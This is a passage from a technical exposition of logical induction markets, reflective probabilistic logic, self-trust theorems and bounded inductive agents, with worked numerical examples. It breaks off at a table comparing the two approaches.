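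The budgeter limits a trader's losses to a stake of b dollars by comparing each new order with what remains of the stake in the worst plausible world. Suppose a trader with a stake of $1 buys 0.4 shares of φ every day at 70 cents a share, which costs 28 cents a day. After three days it has spent 84 cents, and if φ is false it has 16 cents left. The fourth order could lose 28 cents, so the budgeter shrinks it to 16/28, or 4/7, of its size. From the fifth day on, the budgeter blocks the trader completely, because the first four orders at full size would have lost $1.12 if φ is false, which is more than the stake.

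The blocked trader may have been right about φ, so the algorithm runs every trader with every whole-dollar stake. If a trader's possible losses are bounded, some version of it has a large enough stake that it never reaches its limit.

The trading firm combines these versions. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no program can decide which programs always finish in polynomial time. The standard solution is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then doesn't trade that day. Trader number k joins on day k, and its version with stake b has weight 2^−(k + b). On any given day, a trader's versions with stakes above a certain size all make the same trades, so a finite calculation covers them all.

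With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2, however many traders go broke. If one efficient trader exploited the market, its weighted profits would grow without limit while all the others together lost at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too. So it is enough to find prices that the firm can't exploit.

This is the job of the market maker, and it is where Brouwer's theorem comes in. If the firm's order involves m sentences, the possible prices form an m-dimensional cube. Consider the rule

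new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered at the old prices,

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, as the authors cheerfully admit, but it works. The orders are continuous functions of the prices, so the rule is a continuous function from the cube to itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. At the fixed point, the firm either orders no shares of a sentence, buys them at a price of exactly $1, or sells them at a price of exactly 0. None of these can make a profit, whether the sentence is true or false.

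The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, so the market maker searches for rational prices at which the firm's profit on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such prices exist close to the fixed point, again because the orders are continuous. The firm's total profit stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

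The market learns from proofs only through the budgeter, because the market maker does not use the theorems. Once the deductive process releases φ, buying φ for less than $1 carries no risk in any plausible world, so a trader's budget does not limit how much of it they can buy. Traders who keep selling φ lose money in every plausible world until the budgeter stops them.

### A market with one sentence

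Suppose the market contains one sentence, φ, and one trader, which values φ at 70 cents. The trader orders 3 × (0.7 − p) shares when the price is p dollars. The price rule maps p to p + 3 × (0.7 − p), so its fixed point is p = 0.7, where the trader orders nothing.

On day 5 the trader may gain at most 1/32 of a dollar, or about 3.1 cents. The market maker can test some candidate prices:

| Price | Order | Largest possible gain | Acceptable? |
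|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | Buy 0.30 | 12 cents, if φ is true | No |
| $0.67 | Buy 0.09 | 3.0 cents, if φ is true | Yes |
| $0.70 | None | 0 | Yes |
| $0.71 | Sell 0.03 | 2.1 cents, if φ is false | Yes |
| $0.72 | Sell 0.06 | 4.3 cents, if φ is false | No |

Every whole-cent price from 67 to 71 cents passes. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and only 70 cents passes.

If a second trader buys one share whatever the price, the combined order is 1 + 3 × (0.7 − p), which is positive even at p = 1. The fixed point is therefore a price of $1, at which the two traders together buy 0.1 shares. They gain nothing if φ is true and lose 10 cents if it is false.

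A trader whose orders jump at some price can leave the market with no safe price. Suppose it buys one share when the price is below 70 cents and sells one share otherwise. At 69 cents it gains 31 cents if φ is true, and at 70 cents it gains 70 cents if φ is false. No price is safe, for the same reason that no forecast was correct for the drivers who all stayed home or all set out. If the trader instead moves gradually from buying one share at 69.5 cents to selling one at 70.5, it orders nothing at 70 cents, so that price is safe.

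Finding this price takes little computation when there is only one sentence. The market maker can try the midpoint of an interval, keep the upper half if the trader buys or the lower half if it sells, and repeat. In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer based a forecasting method on the same idea and named it defensive forecasting. Before each event, the forecaster works out how a betting opponent would respond to every possible forecast, then announces one at which the opponent can't gain. If the opponent's bets are designed to profit from poor calibration, the forecasts will be calibrated, with no assumptions about what causes the events.

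Logical induction applies this defence to many sentences at once and to all efficient opponents. With several sentences, halving the interval no longer works, because the order for one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others.

### What one day costs

Garrabrant and colleagues state no running time for their algorithm. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries out prices. The parts of the algorithm still show which steps take the most computation.

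| Part | Work on day n | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Run the first n traders on the list | Each has a polynomial time limit, but no single polynomial covers them all |
| Budgeter | Value each trader's holdings in every plausible world | m sentences have up to 2ᵐ combinations of truth values, or about 10¹⁵ for m = 50 |
| Market maker | Try out rational prices for all sentences in the order | 20 sentences priced in whole cents have about 10⁴⁰ combinations |

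A computer that tested 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need more than 300 trillion years to go through all 10⁴⁰. A grid of whole cents is also far too coarse. The profit limit halves every day and is about 10⁻⁹ dollars on day 30. The gradual trader above changes its order by two shares within a one-cent price range, so the market maker would have to find its safe price to within about 10⁻¹¹ dollars. A grid that fine has 10²²⁰ points for 20 sentences with traders like this one.

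Checking a single combination of prices is easy by comparison. The market maker must guard against all worlds, including absurd ones, so it can find the largest possible gain on each sentence separately and add these up. Finding prices that pass is harder. Some search methods are better than brute force, but finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is in general as hard as any problem in PPAD, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely.

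The order of the list of traders also causes delays. If the list is sorted by program length, a trader whose program is 100 bits long is roughly number 10³⁰, so it joins the market around day 10³⁰, with a weight of about 2 to the power of minus 10³⁰. A different order can put any chosen trader first, but it moves others back.

### The market has to be slower than its traders

Some of the computation is unavoidable, because no polynomial-time program can compute the prices of a logical inductor. Suppose one could. For each day n, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader could run the price program in advance, buy a share if the price will be below 50 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell one otherwise. Each order is a fixed number, so it is a continuous function of the posted price. The trader earns at least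 50 cents on each bet, and if it waits for the deductive process to confirm one bet before making the next, it never risks more than $1. It would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible if the prices are those of a logical inductor.

The same argument shows that any computable market loses to a trader with enough time to run the market's own program. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves a similar pair of results for an ordinary asset with a changing price. Given a program that computes the price path, with a change at every step, some trader profits at every step. Conversely, for every computable trader that states its positions as exact fractions, there is a computable price path on which it never makes a profit, because the price moves against each position. For example, if the price starts at 100 and moves by 10 per cent each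 time, and a trader first holds one share, then bets on a fall, then does nothing, the price goes from 100 to 90, 99 and 108.9. The trader loses 10 on the first move and 9 on the second, for a total of 19.

Whichever side can compute the other's next move wins, and they can't both do so. Svozil compares this to Matching Pennies, with the trader playing Even and the market playing Odd. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives the advantage to the market, which can run all its traders, while none of them has time to run the market. The market's task is harder than that of Svozil's price path, because it has no control over which sentences turn out to be true and so has to find prices that are safe either way.

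A designer can therefore reduce the computation by weakening the traders. If traders may use only about n² steps on day n, the market's prices can be computed faster, but the market is guaranteed to learn only the patterns that such traders can find. *Logical Induction* predicts a further trade-off between how long a day's prices take to compute and how quickly they approach their limits, and leaves it as an open problem.

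Dropping traders that will never earn anything would also help, but a program can't reliably identify them. Svozil considers an asset whose price rises by 1 every day, and a trader that buys it only after a given computation has halted. This trader eventually profits if and only if the computation halts, so deciding whether such traders will ever profit would require solving the halting problem.

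A different algorithm might find good prices without simulating any traders, but its prices would still be those of some market that contains every efficient trader. For any logical inductor, we can build this market by adding one trader that takes the opposite side of everybody else's combined order at the inductor's prices, so that supply equals demand at those prices. The others' winnings are bounded, so the new trader's losses are too, and with a large enough stake it never runs out of money.

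### Guarantees without a date

The criterion forbids unlimited profits but allows any finite profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A market can therefore price every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", at 50 cents for the first trillion days and still be a logical inductor.

The algorithm in "Logical Induction" does better than the criterion requires because it limits how much each trader can win. The firm is never more than $1 ahead, and the other traders lose at most $2 between them. Trader number k with a stake of b dollars can therefore never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k + b) dollars. For trader number 100 with a stake of $1, the limit is about $7.6 × 10³⁰. If this trader buys one share whenever a certain kind of theorem costs less than 90 cents, and earns just over 10 cents each time, the limit allows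 the market to underprice these theorems more than 10³¹ times.

A cleverer trader reinvests its winnings. Each time it puts all its money into a theorem priced at 90 cents, its wealth grows by a ninth, and it reaches the limit after fewer than 700 bets. That number is comparable to the maximum of 657 similar mistakes for the reflective predictor in an earlier section. But the trader can reinvest only after the deductive process has confirmed the theorem. If the nth theorem takes until day 2ⁿ to confirm, the trader bets on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its sixth bet comes on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. The argument puts no useful limit on the number of pricing mistakes between bets.

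No program can compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which φ's price stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. If one could, we could decide whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin, and a day after the program's date for that margin, on which φ's price is below $1 by more than the margin. If φ isn't a theorem, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always end, but no program can decide which sentences arithmetic can prove. The convergence rate of every logical inductor is therefore uncomputable.

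A critic can fairly say that we can't use the theorems to judge the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. They are about infinitely many days, so they don't help someone decide whether to trust a price of 90 cents today.

Garrabrant and colleagues largely agree. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and acknowledge its poor convergence bounds. The algorithm also does not choose which sentences are worth thinking about, as a reasoner with a decision to make would have to. They defend the criterion as a partial description of good reasoning with limited resources. They collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such reasoning and designed the algorithm for only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, but it turned out to have ten of the others as well.

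They also answer the narrower complaint that checking the nth sentence on day n is arbitrary. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences of an efficient sequence each form an efficient sequence too, so the market eventually learns at least two sentences a day. By the same argument, it eventually learns the first n² sentences by day n, or any other polynomial number of them.

The defence justifies the criterion as a definition, much as a definition of a fair price can be useful to people who can't compute one. But it doesn't show that the prices on any given day can be trusted. That would require bounds for particular kinds of sentence, with known, short confirmation times.

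### An oracle in place of the search

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's, so an oracle might be able to set prices in place of the market maker. Bounded oracle induction does this with a resource-limited reflective oracle, like those in the previous section. Its market is a program that outputs a random string of bits, and each string represents a world. The price of a statement is the probability that the program's output satisfies it.

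To produce an output, the program usually picks a trader and a stake at random and gets a statement about the world from the trader. It then samples from its own output distribution, restricted to worlds where that statement is true. This requires its own probabilities, which it finds through a binary search, querying the oracle about itself. Because the oracle's answers must be consistent, the program doesn't need to search for a fixed point. If the trader runs out of time or money, the program samples without this restriction, which amounts to placing no bet.

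Bets also take a simpler form, in which each trader spreads $1 over the possible worlds every day. The trader receives the amount it put on the real world divided by the market's probability for that world. Suppose the market gives a statement B a probability of 25 per cent, and a trader spreads its whole dollar over the worlds where B is true, in proportion to the market's probabilities for them. The trader receives $4 if B is true, a profit of $3, and loses its dollar if B is false. Buying four shares of B at 25 cents each has the same result.

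This form shows why the traders can't all win. The market's distribution is almost exactly the weighted average of the traders' distributions, so their payouts in any world add up to almost exactly what they staked. The rest of the market's distribution comes from a small share of purely random output, which halves every day and keeps every world's probability above zero.

The price program is fast if the oracle's computing time isn't counted. The running time the oracle must cover is polynomial in the traders' time limit and in the number of bits the market considers. But the hard computation has only moved into the oracle, which must answer consistently about exponentially many possible queries. The program even uses the oracle to find out whether complicated logical formulas can be true. The new bets are also more restricted in one respect, since no trader can risk more than $1 a day.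 Most of the traders in the proofs about logical inductors respect this limit, but some would need changes, including those used to prove the theorem on calibration with feedback. The claim that these changes are possible, and that the new market therefore has all the properties of the old one, began as a conjecture.

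## What a probabilistic reasoner can believe about itself

Arithmetic can describe the program that sets the prices in a logical inductor's market. The market therefore includes sentences about its own prices, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents". An agent that plans ahead needs beliefs like these about itself, but they bring back the liar paradox.

### A language with a symbol for its own probabilities

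In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent language with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, the diagonal lemma would provide a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Logicians usually respond by stacking languages, so that each defines truth only for the ones below it, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third way in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a result that came from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an excerpt published in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that the second response puts no limit on how many sentences are undefined, and that many of these are not paradoxes.

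Suppose a function P gives a probability to every sentence of a language that also has a symbol for P. P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and P('φ') is the expression for that probability inside the language. P has to be coherent, which means that one can spread a total weight of 1 over the models of the axioms so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true.

Coherence does not tie the symbol to the function. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out, a coherent P could give φ probability 1 and still be certain that P('φ') is not 1. The obvious remedy is to require, for all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b,

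a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

No coherent P meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the requirement makes P assign probability 1 to P('G') < 1, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 1, and the other direction of the requirement puts P(G) below 1, which is again a contradiction.

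Christiano and his coauthors keep only one direction, and call it the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.7, for example, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.699 and 0.701. The same holds for every other open interval with rational endpoints that contains 0.7. P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.7.

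Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, shows why this matters with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". As with the liar machine, the only consistent probability is the threshold, 0.3. If P assigned probability 1 to this exact value, it would have to assign the sentence probability 0. Instead, P assigns probability 0.3 to the sentence's probability being slightly under 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or slightly over.

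The tiny bit has to be smaller than every positive rational number. A commenter on the announcement shows this with a sentence V that states P('V') = 0. If P(V) were above 1/n for some whole number n, P would assign probability 1 to P('V') > 1/n and therefore probability 0 to V, which is a contradiction. So P(V) is 0, and P assigns probability 1 to P('V') > 0. By the reflection principle, P also assigns probability 1 to P('V') < 1/n for every n. The models to which P gives weight must therefore contain infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but below every positive fraction.

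### Why such a P exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as the proof for reflective oracles does. For each coherent P′, let f(P′) be the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement a < P('φ') < b that is true of P′. Any P′ that belongs to f(P′) satisfies the reflection principle.

The coherent functions that assign probability 1 to the axioms form a convex and compact set. Each f(P′) is convex, and it is non-empty because one can take any model of the axioms, interpret the symbol P in it as P′, and assign probability 1 to that model.

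The graph of f is closed because the intervals are open. With closed intervals, a sequence of values could enter an interval only at its limit, so certainty would be required only at the limit. The definition of a reflective oracle leaves the oracle's answer unspecified in a tie for the same reason. In the discussion of the announcement, one of the researchers says they had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" without success.

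### What the principle costs

No program can compute P. P gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so rounding its values would solve the consistent guessing problem from an earlier section.

P also can't believe that it satisfies the principle. The sentence G, which says that its own probability is below 1, has probability 1, since the first half of the argument above still holds. So G is false although P is certain of it, and P is wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount. Suppose P gave positive probability to the statement that its own values are coherent and obey the reflection principle for all φ, a and b. In any model where this statement holds, the same argument applies inside the model and gives P('G') = 1, which makes G false there. These models would have positive weight, which contradicts P(G) = 1.

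P therefore gives probability 0 to a true statement about itself. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states this result. It ended the hope of obtaining functions that trust themselves more by repeatedly conditioning on P's reliability, which would have been possible if P had given that statement even a small probability. A commenter asked whether allowing a fixed error ε inside the principle would help. Another recalled that Christiano had a proof that it doesn't when ε is small, but nobody in the discussion wrote out the proof.

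Long chains of trust cause a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Someone must press a button at least once, and each day a new agent can do it. Each agent presses only if it is not certain that a later one will. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* analyzes this for agents with a reflective oracle. Let Bᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i or any later agent presses. If the oracle gave Bᵢ a probability below 1 of outputting 1, it would also give Bᵢ₊₁ a probability below 1. Agent i would then press, so Bᵢ would certainly output 1, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give every Bᵢ probability 1. Each agent is then certain that a later one will press, so none does. This is consistent because the programs search forever, and the oracle may assign any output to a program that never halts. Christiano's logic fails in a similar way, although the proof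 is different.

*How to express self-referential probability* instead allows gaps in the probabilities. It extends Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences have no truth value, so a paradoxical sentence may get only a range, such as "at least 0 and at most 1". In that setting, an agent can consistently know its own probabilities if the principle that it knows them is stated with a truth predicate. But a range from 0 to 1 gives no guidance on how to bet.

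### What the market learns about today's prices

A logical inductor is computable, and its errors about itself are ordinary numbers that shrink over time. Let Pₙ be the prices on day n and φ₁, φ₂, … a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down. Choose lower and upper limits aₙ and bₙ and margins δₙ, also efficiently, with margins that shrink to zero. The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues provides errors εₙ that shrink to zero such that, on every day n,

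- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose the limits are 60 and 80 cents and the margin is 1 cent. The statement "the price is between 60 and 80 cents" eventually costs almost $1 if the price is 70 cents, and almost nothing if the price is 85 cents. If the price is 80.5 cents, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the statement's cost, because the price is within 1 cent of a limit.

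To see why the margin is necessary, consider a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p, for some fixed p such as 0.3. The theorem on paradox resistance states that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

Suppose instead that the price were below 25 cents on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ is true, so a trader who buys a share gains at least 75 cents. The trader's orders have to be continuous, so it starts buying at 29 cents and gradually increases its order to a full share as the price falls to 25. It always buys below 30 cents, so every trade wins. It waits for the deductive process to confirm each bet before making the next, so its risk stays bounded while its profits grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. If the price were above 35 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell shares and gain at least 35 cents on each. The argument also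 works for any other distance from 30 cents.

On each day χₙ is either true or false, because the price is either below 30 cents or not. If the proportion of true sentences in this sequence converges, calibration requires it to converge to 30 per cent, so the price is just below 30 cents on about three days in ten. A reflective oracle flips a weighted coin for the liar machine, and an inductor gets the same effect from tiny price differences that no trader can exploit.

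The sentence "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.3" is equivalent to χₙ, so it also costs about 30 cents. The market therefore never assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to its own price being below 0.3, even though traders can see that price. Traders can't correct this because their orders must depend continuously on the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at the threshold. An introspection theorem would therefore be false without a margin around the threshold.

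### Deferring to tomorrow's prices

A reasoner should also expect its later opinions to be better informed. Let m be a day after n, such as the next one, and let Eₙ(X) be the estimate that today's prices imply for a quantity X between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) → 0.

If today's prices implied that φ would cost 10 cents more tomorrow, a trader could buy φ today and sell it tomorrow, after selling a claim on tomorrow's price to lock in the profit. But the formula does not say that a high price tomorrow would be good evidence for φ. That is the content of the self-trust theorem. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let w be a weight that depends on tomorrow's price. It is 0 if that price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. Then

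Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≳ p · Eₙ(w),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose p is 0.8 and today's estimate of w is 0.5. Today's estimate that φ is true, counted with weight w, must then be at least about 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.8, so on the supposition that φ will cost more than 80 cents tomorrow, today's probability for φ is at least about 80 per cent.

Suppose the left side were more than 5 cents too low on infinitely many days. On each such day, a trader can buy a claim that pays w dollars if φ is true and sell 0.8 claims that each pay w dollars whether or not φ is true, which leaves it with more than 5 cents. The next day, φ's new price is known, and so is w. If w is 0, the claims are worthless and the trader keeps the money. If w is positive, φ costs more than 80 cents, so the trader can sell w shares of φ for more than the 0.8w dollars it owes on the claims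 it sold. If φ turns out to be true, the claim it bought pays the w dollars it owes on those shares. The trader keeps at least 5 cents either way and can repeat this forever.

This argument needs the gradual weight because the trader's second order is for w shares and has to be a continuous function of the price. The theorem would also be false with a sharp threshold. Take a sentence that is true exactly when tomorrow's price for it is below 30 cents. If w were 1 at every price above 30 cents, the left side would be 0, because the sentence is false at those prices. But the price would be above 30 cents on up to 70 per cent of days, so the right side could be about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With a gradual weight and a δ of 1 cent, a price of 30.01 cents has a weight of only 0.01, so both sides go to zero as the price settles at 30 cents.

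### Why Löb's theorem does not forbid this

By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusts only proofs can't prove that everything it will prove later is true. Self-trust is instead an approximate relation between prices, and it always allows for tomorrow's price being wrong. If we set p to 1, meaning complete trust, no price is above p, so w is always 0 and the theorem reduces to 0 ≥ 0. For a lower p, φ may still be false with a probability of up to about 1 − p after the price has risen above p. Löb's proof doesn't apply to self-trust because it requires a chain of implications that each hold with certainty, and self-trust provides none.

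The market's confidence in arithmetic is just as limited. For any computable function f, the price of "no arithmetic proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction" converges to $1 as n grows. The price of "arithmetic is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, converges to something below $1 because arithmetic can't prove this sentence.

The inequality guarantees little, however, when today's estimate of w is close to zero. Both sides are then close to zero, so it holds almost automatically, and their ratio can be nearly anything. The market may therefore be badly wrong about what would follow from an event to which it assigns a very low probability, and for an agent, such events include the actions it rejects.

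### Choosing by conditional expectation

An inductor has prices but makes no decisions. The natural way to turn it into an agent is to compute, for each action a, the expected reward U on the supposition that the agent takes a,

Eₙ(U | a) = Eₙ(U · 1(agent takes a)) / Pₙ(agent takes a),

and to choose the action with the highest value. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that this approach fails, and credit the point to Garrabrant.

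Suppose the left door pays 50 cents each day and the right door pays $1, but the agent estimates from current market prices that the right door pays 10 cents, so it goes left. A trader who knows better can bet on "the agent goes right and gets $1", but the bet loses because the agent doesn't go right. If the trader also sells "the agent goes right" as a hedge, it breaks even at best. Traders who undervalue the right door don't lose money either. If prices are the same the next day, the agent goes left again. As this repeats, the price of "the agent goes right" falls towards zero, and the agent's estimate for the right door becomes a ratio of two negligible prices that no trader has a reason to correct. Market prices are then entirely accurate about what the agent will do and earn, but the agent earns 50 cents a day when it could earn $1.

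The 2013 logic has the same defect even though its P has no computational limits. In an example from the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, an agent can take a sure $5 or an option that pays $10 unless a sentence G is true. G is the sentence "G has probability below 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and the option is worth $9. Yet there seems to be a coherent, reflective P for which the agent certainly takes the $5. Inside the language, the agent has an infinitesimal probability of choosing the option, and the reflection principle doesn't constrain the probabilities P assigns conditional on that choice. P may then give G a probability above 1/2, which makes the option look worse than $5. A reply in the same discussion explains why a stronger principle wouldn't easily help. To judge a rejected action correctly, the agent has to imagine a coherent world in which it takes that action, but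 it wouldn't take it in any world where its reasoning is sound.

### Forced exploration

The standard remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally. If it picks a door at random on 1 per cent of days, bets on the right door pay out often enough for traders to correct the price. Half of these random picks are the left door, which costs the agent 50 cents each time, so the average cost is 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25 cents a day. The agent can also explore less often over time. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it will explore about 14 times in the first million days and never stop entirely, but its average daily loss will shrink towards zero. These sums assume that no single mistake is ruinous. Testing an action such as driving off a bridge could destroy the agent.

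Exploration also changes what the agent learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from an earlier section, mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and a lone defector gets 1. Suppose two copies of an agent both cooperate except when they explore, and each explores independently. When one defects, the other is nearly always cooperating, so each learns that defecting yields almost 1 and starts to defect on purpose. After that, cooperating while exploring yields almost 0, so neither copy has a reason to switch back. The copies had a reason to cooperate because their actions were correlated, and independent exploration breaks that correlation.

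Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a program nearly always has access to independent randomness in practice, since an adversary could predict the program only by knowing its exact memory state and all its inputs. They still object to a theory of rational choice that depends on such randomness. Their main criticism is of regret, the difference between the reward the best option would have given and the reward the agent got. With independent randomness, known learning methods can push average regret to zero.

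They show that low regret can be a bad aim. Let p be the probability that an agent takes option 1, and suppose option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 while option 2 pays p/4 more than that. If the agent always takes option 1, it gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 would have paid 1. If it always takes option 2, both options pay 1/4, so it has no regret but gets only a third as much. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have long disagreed about, and a causal decision theorist would still take option 2. But it shows that low regret and high income are different goals when payoffs depend on how the agent chooses.

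### Hypotheses that bid for the decision

Oesterheld and colleagues give up on estimating the value of rejected actions. Their bounded rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions, each with finitely many options and a reward between 0 and 1, and tries to do well only in the current round. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. The class of hypotheses could contain, for instance, all programs whose running time in round t is proportional to some function g(t).

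The criterion has two parts:

- The agent does not overestimate: the average of its estimates minus its rewards has a limit of at most zero, or at least ends up below every positive number.
- The agent covers every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a set of test rounds, in which it did what the hypothesis recommended, and the rewards there must fall short of the promises. More exactly, the sum of rewards minus promises over the tests so far goes to minus infinity, measured at the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

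The agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that promises an attractive reward only if the agent has repeatedly received less than that hypothesis promised. The criterion does not refer to the reward an untaken option would have given.

This matters in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take a sure 1/2 or a box that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure 1/2, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options and always took the better one would contradict itself, like Odd in Matching Pennies. For an inductive agent, one hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 1/2. That option always pays 1/2, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2 from some round on. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn 1/2 on average, which requires taking the sure option in nearly all rounds.

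By the same reasoning, if an efficient program can always identify an option with a reward of at least L, the agent's long-run average reward is at least L. If an option's reward is a distant binary digit of π and no efficient method predicts those digits, the agent learns to value it at 1/2. In Newcomb's original problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small visible prize. The inductive agent learns to leave the small prize, as evidential decision theory recommends.

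### The auction and its overhead

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of that reward.

Suppose one hypothesis promises 1 but has only 0.6 in its account, and another promises 1/2 and has enough to cover it. The first can bid only 0.6, but still wins. If its recommendation earns 0.2, its balance drops to 0.2, and the second hypothesis wins the next round. Every account also receives a small allowance each round so that failed hypotheses can bid again. For example, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) in round n, from the moment it joins. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid out per round shrinks to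 zero. Balances never become negative, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the sum of all allowances. Under this rule, that sum is about 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.00002 per round.

The auction therefore explores without a random number generator, and it tests a hypothesis less often the more the results fall short of the hypothesis's bids. The allowance determines how soon a hypothesis is first tested. Under the rule above, the tenth hypothesis needs about 5 × 10²² rounds to save up for a bid of 1/2. If we replace n by its square root, it needs only about 800 rounds, but the limit on overestimation after a million rounds rises to about 0.003 per round. The criterion permits both rules and, like the guarantees for logical inductors, gives no time bound.

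Each round takes little computation, because the agent only runs a finite number of active hypotheses and finds the largest bid. The number of active hypotheses can grow as slowly as we like. If every hypothesis runs in time O(g(t)), the agent runs in time O(g(t)·q(t)), where q can also grow as slowly as we like, as long as it is unbounded and easy to compute. The factor q can't be removed. If the agent ran in time O(g(t)), some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it. The same diagonal argument makes a logical inductor slower than its traders, but here the agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses.

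### What happens when these agents play each other

When two inductive agents play the same game in every round, each earns at least its maximin payoff in the long run. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a fixed action against a hostile opponent. Many outcomes remain possible, because for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of inductive agents plays arbitrarily close to that pattern.

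In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the maximin payoff is 1/3, so two agents can settle on cooperating nearly all the time. Suppose each states an estimate of 1/2, and both cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds. In the other rounds, chosen at random, one agent defects while the other tests every hypothesis that promises more than 1/2 and recommends the action the testing agent is taking. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets only 1/3 in each test, so its record gets worse without limit, and the agent may go on rejecting it. Both agents earn at least 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 on average, so neither agent's estimate is too high. Each agent cares only about the current round, so they aren't cooperating for fear of later punishment. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with regret-minimising learners, which necessarily end up defecting.

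The result supports cooperation less strongly than it may seem to. The two agents share a schedule for when to cooperate and when to test, much as players with a reflective oracle need to share the oracle. The tests are also unrepresentative. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for defecting would be right in the ordinary rounds, when the other player cooperates, but the agent never tests it in those rounds. In Matching Pennies, where the maximin payoff of a fixed action is zero, the same construction lets Even win 99 per cent of rounds while Odd still meets the criterion. The theorem doesn't settle whether the agents produced by the auction would cooperate.

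### Pricing first or bidding directly

Both constructions run an internal market, and *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places them in an older line of work on learning programs made of competing parts. In the Hayek machine, for example, the parts bid for the right to act, and each winner pays the previous one. A part can therefore profit by leaving the world in a state that others will pay for, which lets the market learn multi-step plans. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, no one receives the winning bid, which fits an agent that cares only about the current round.

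| | Price sentences, then choose | Let hypotheses bid |
|---|---|---|
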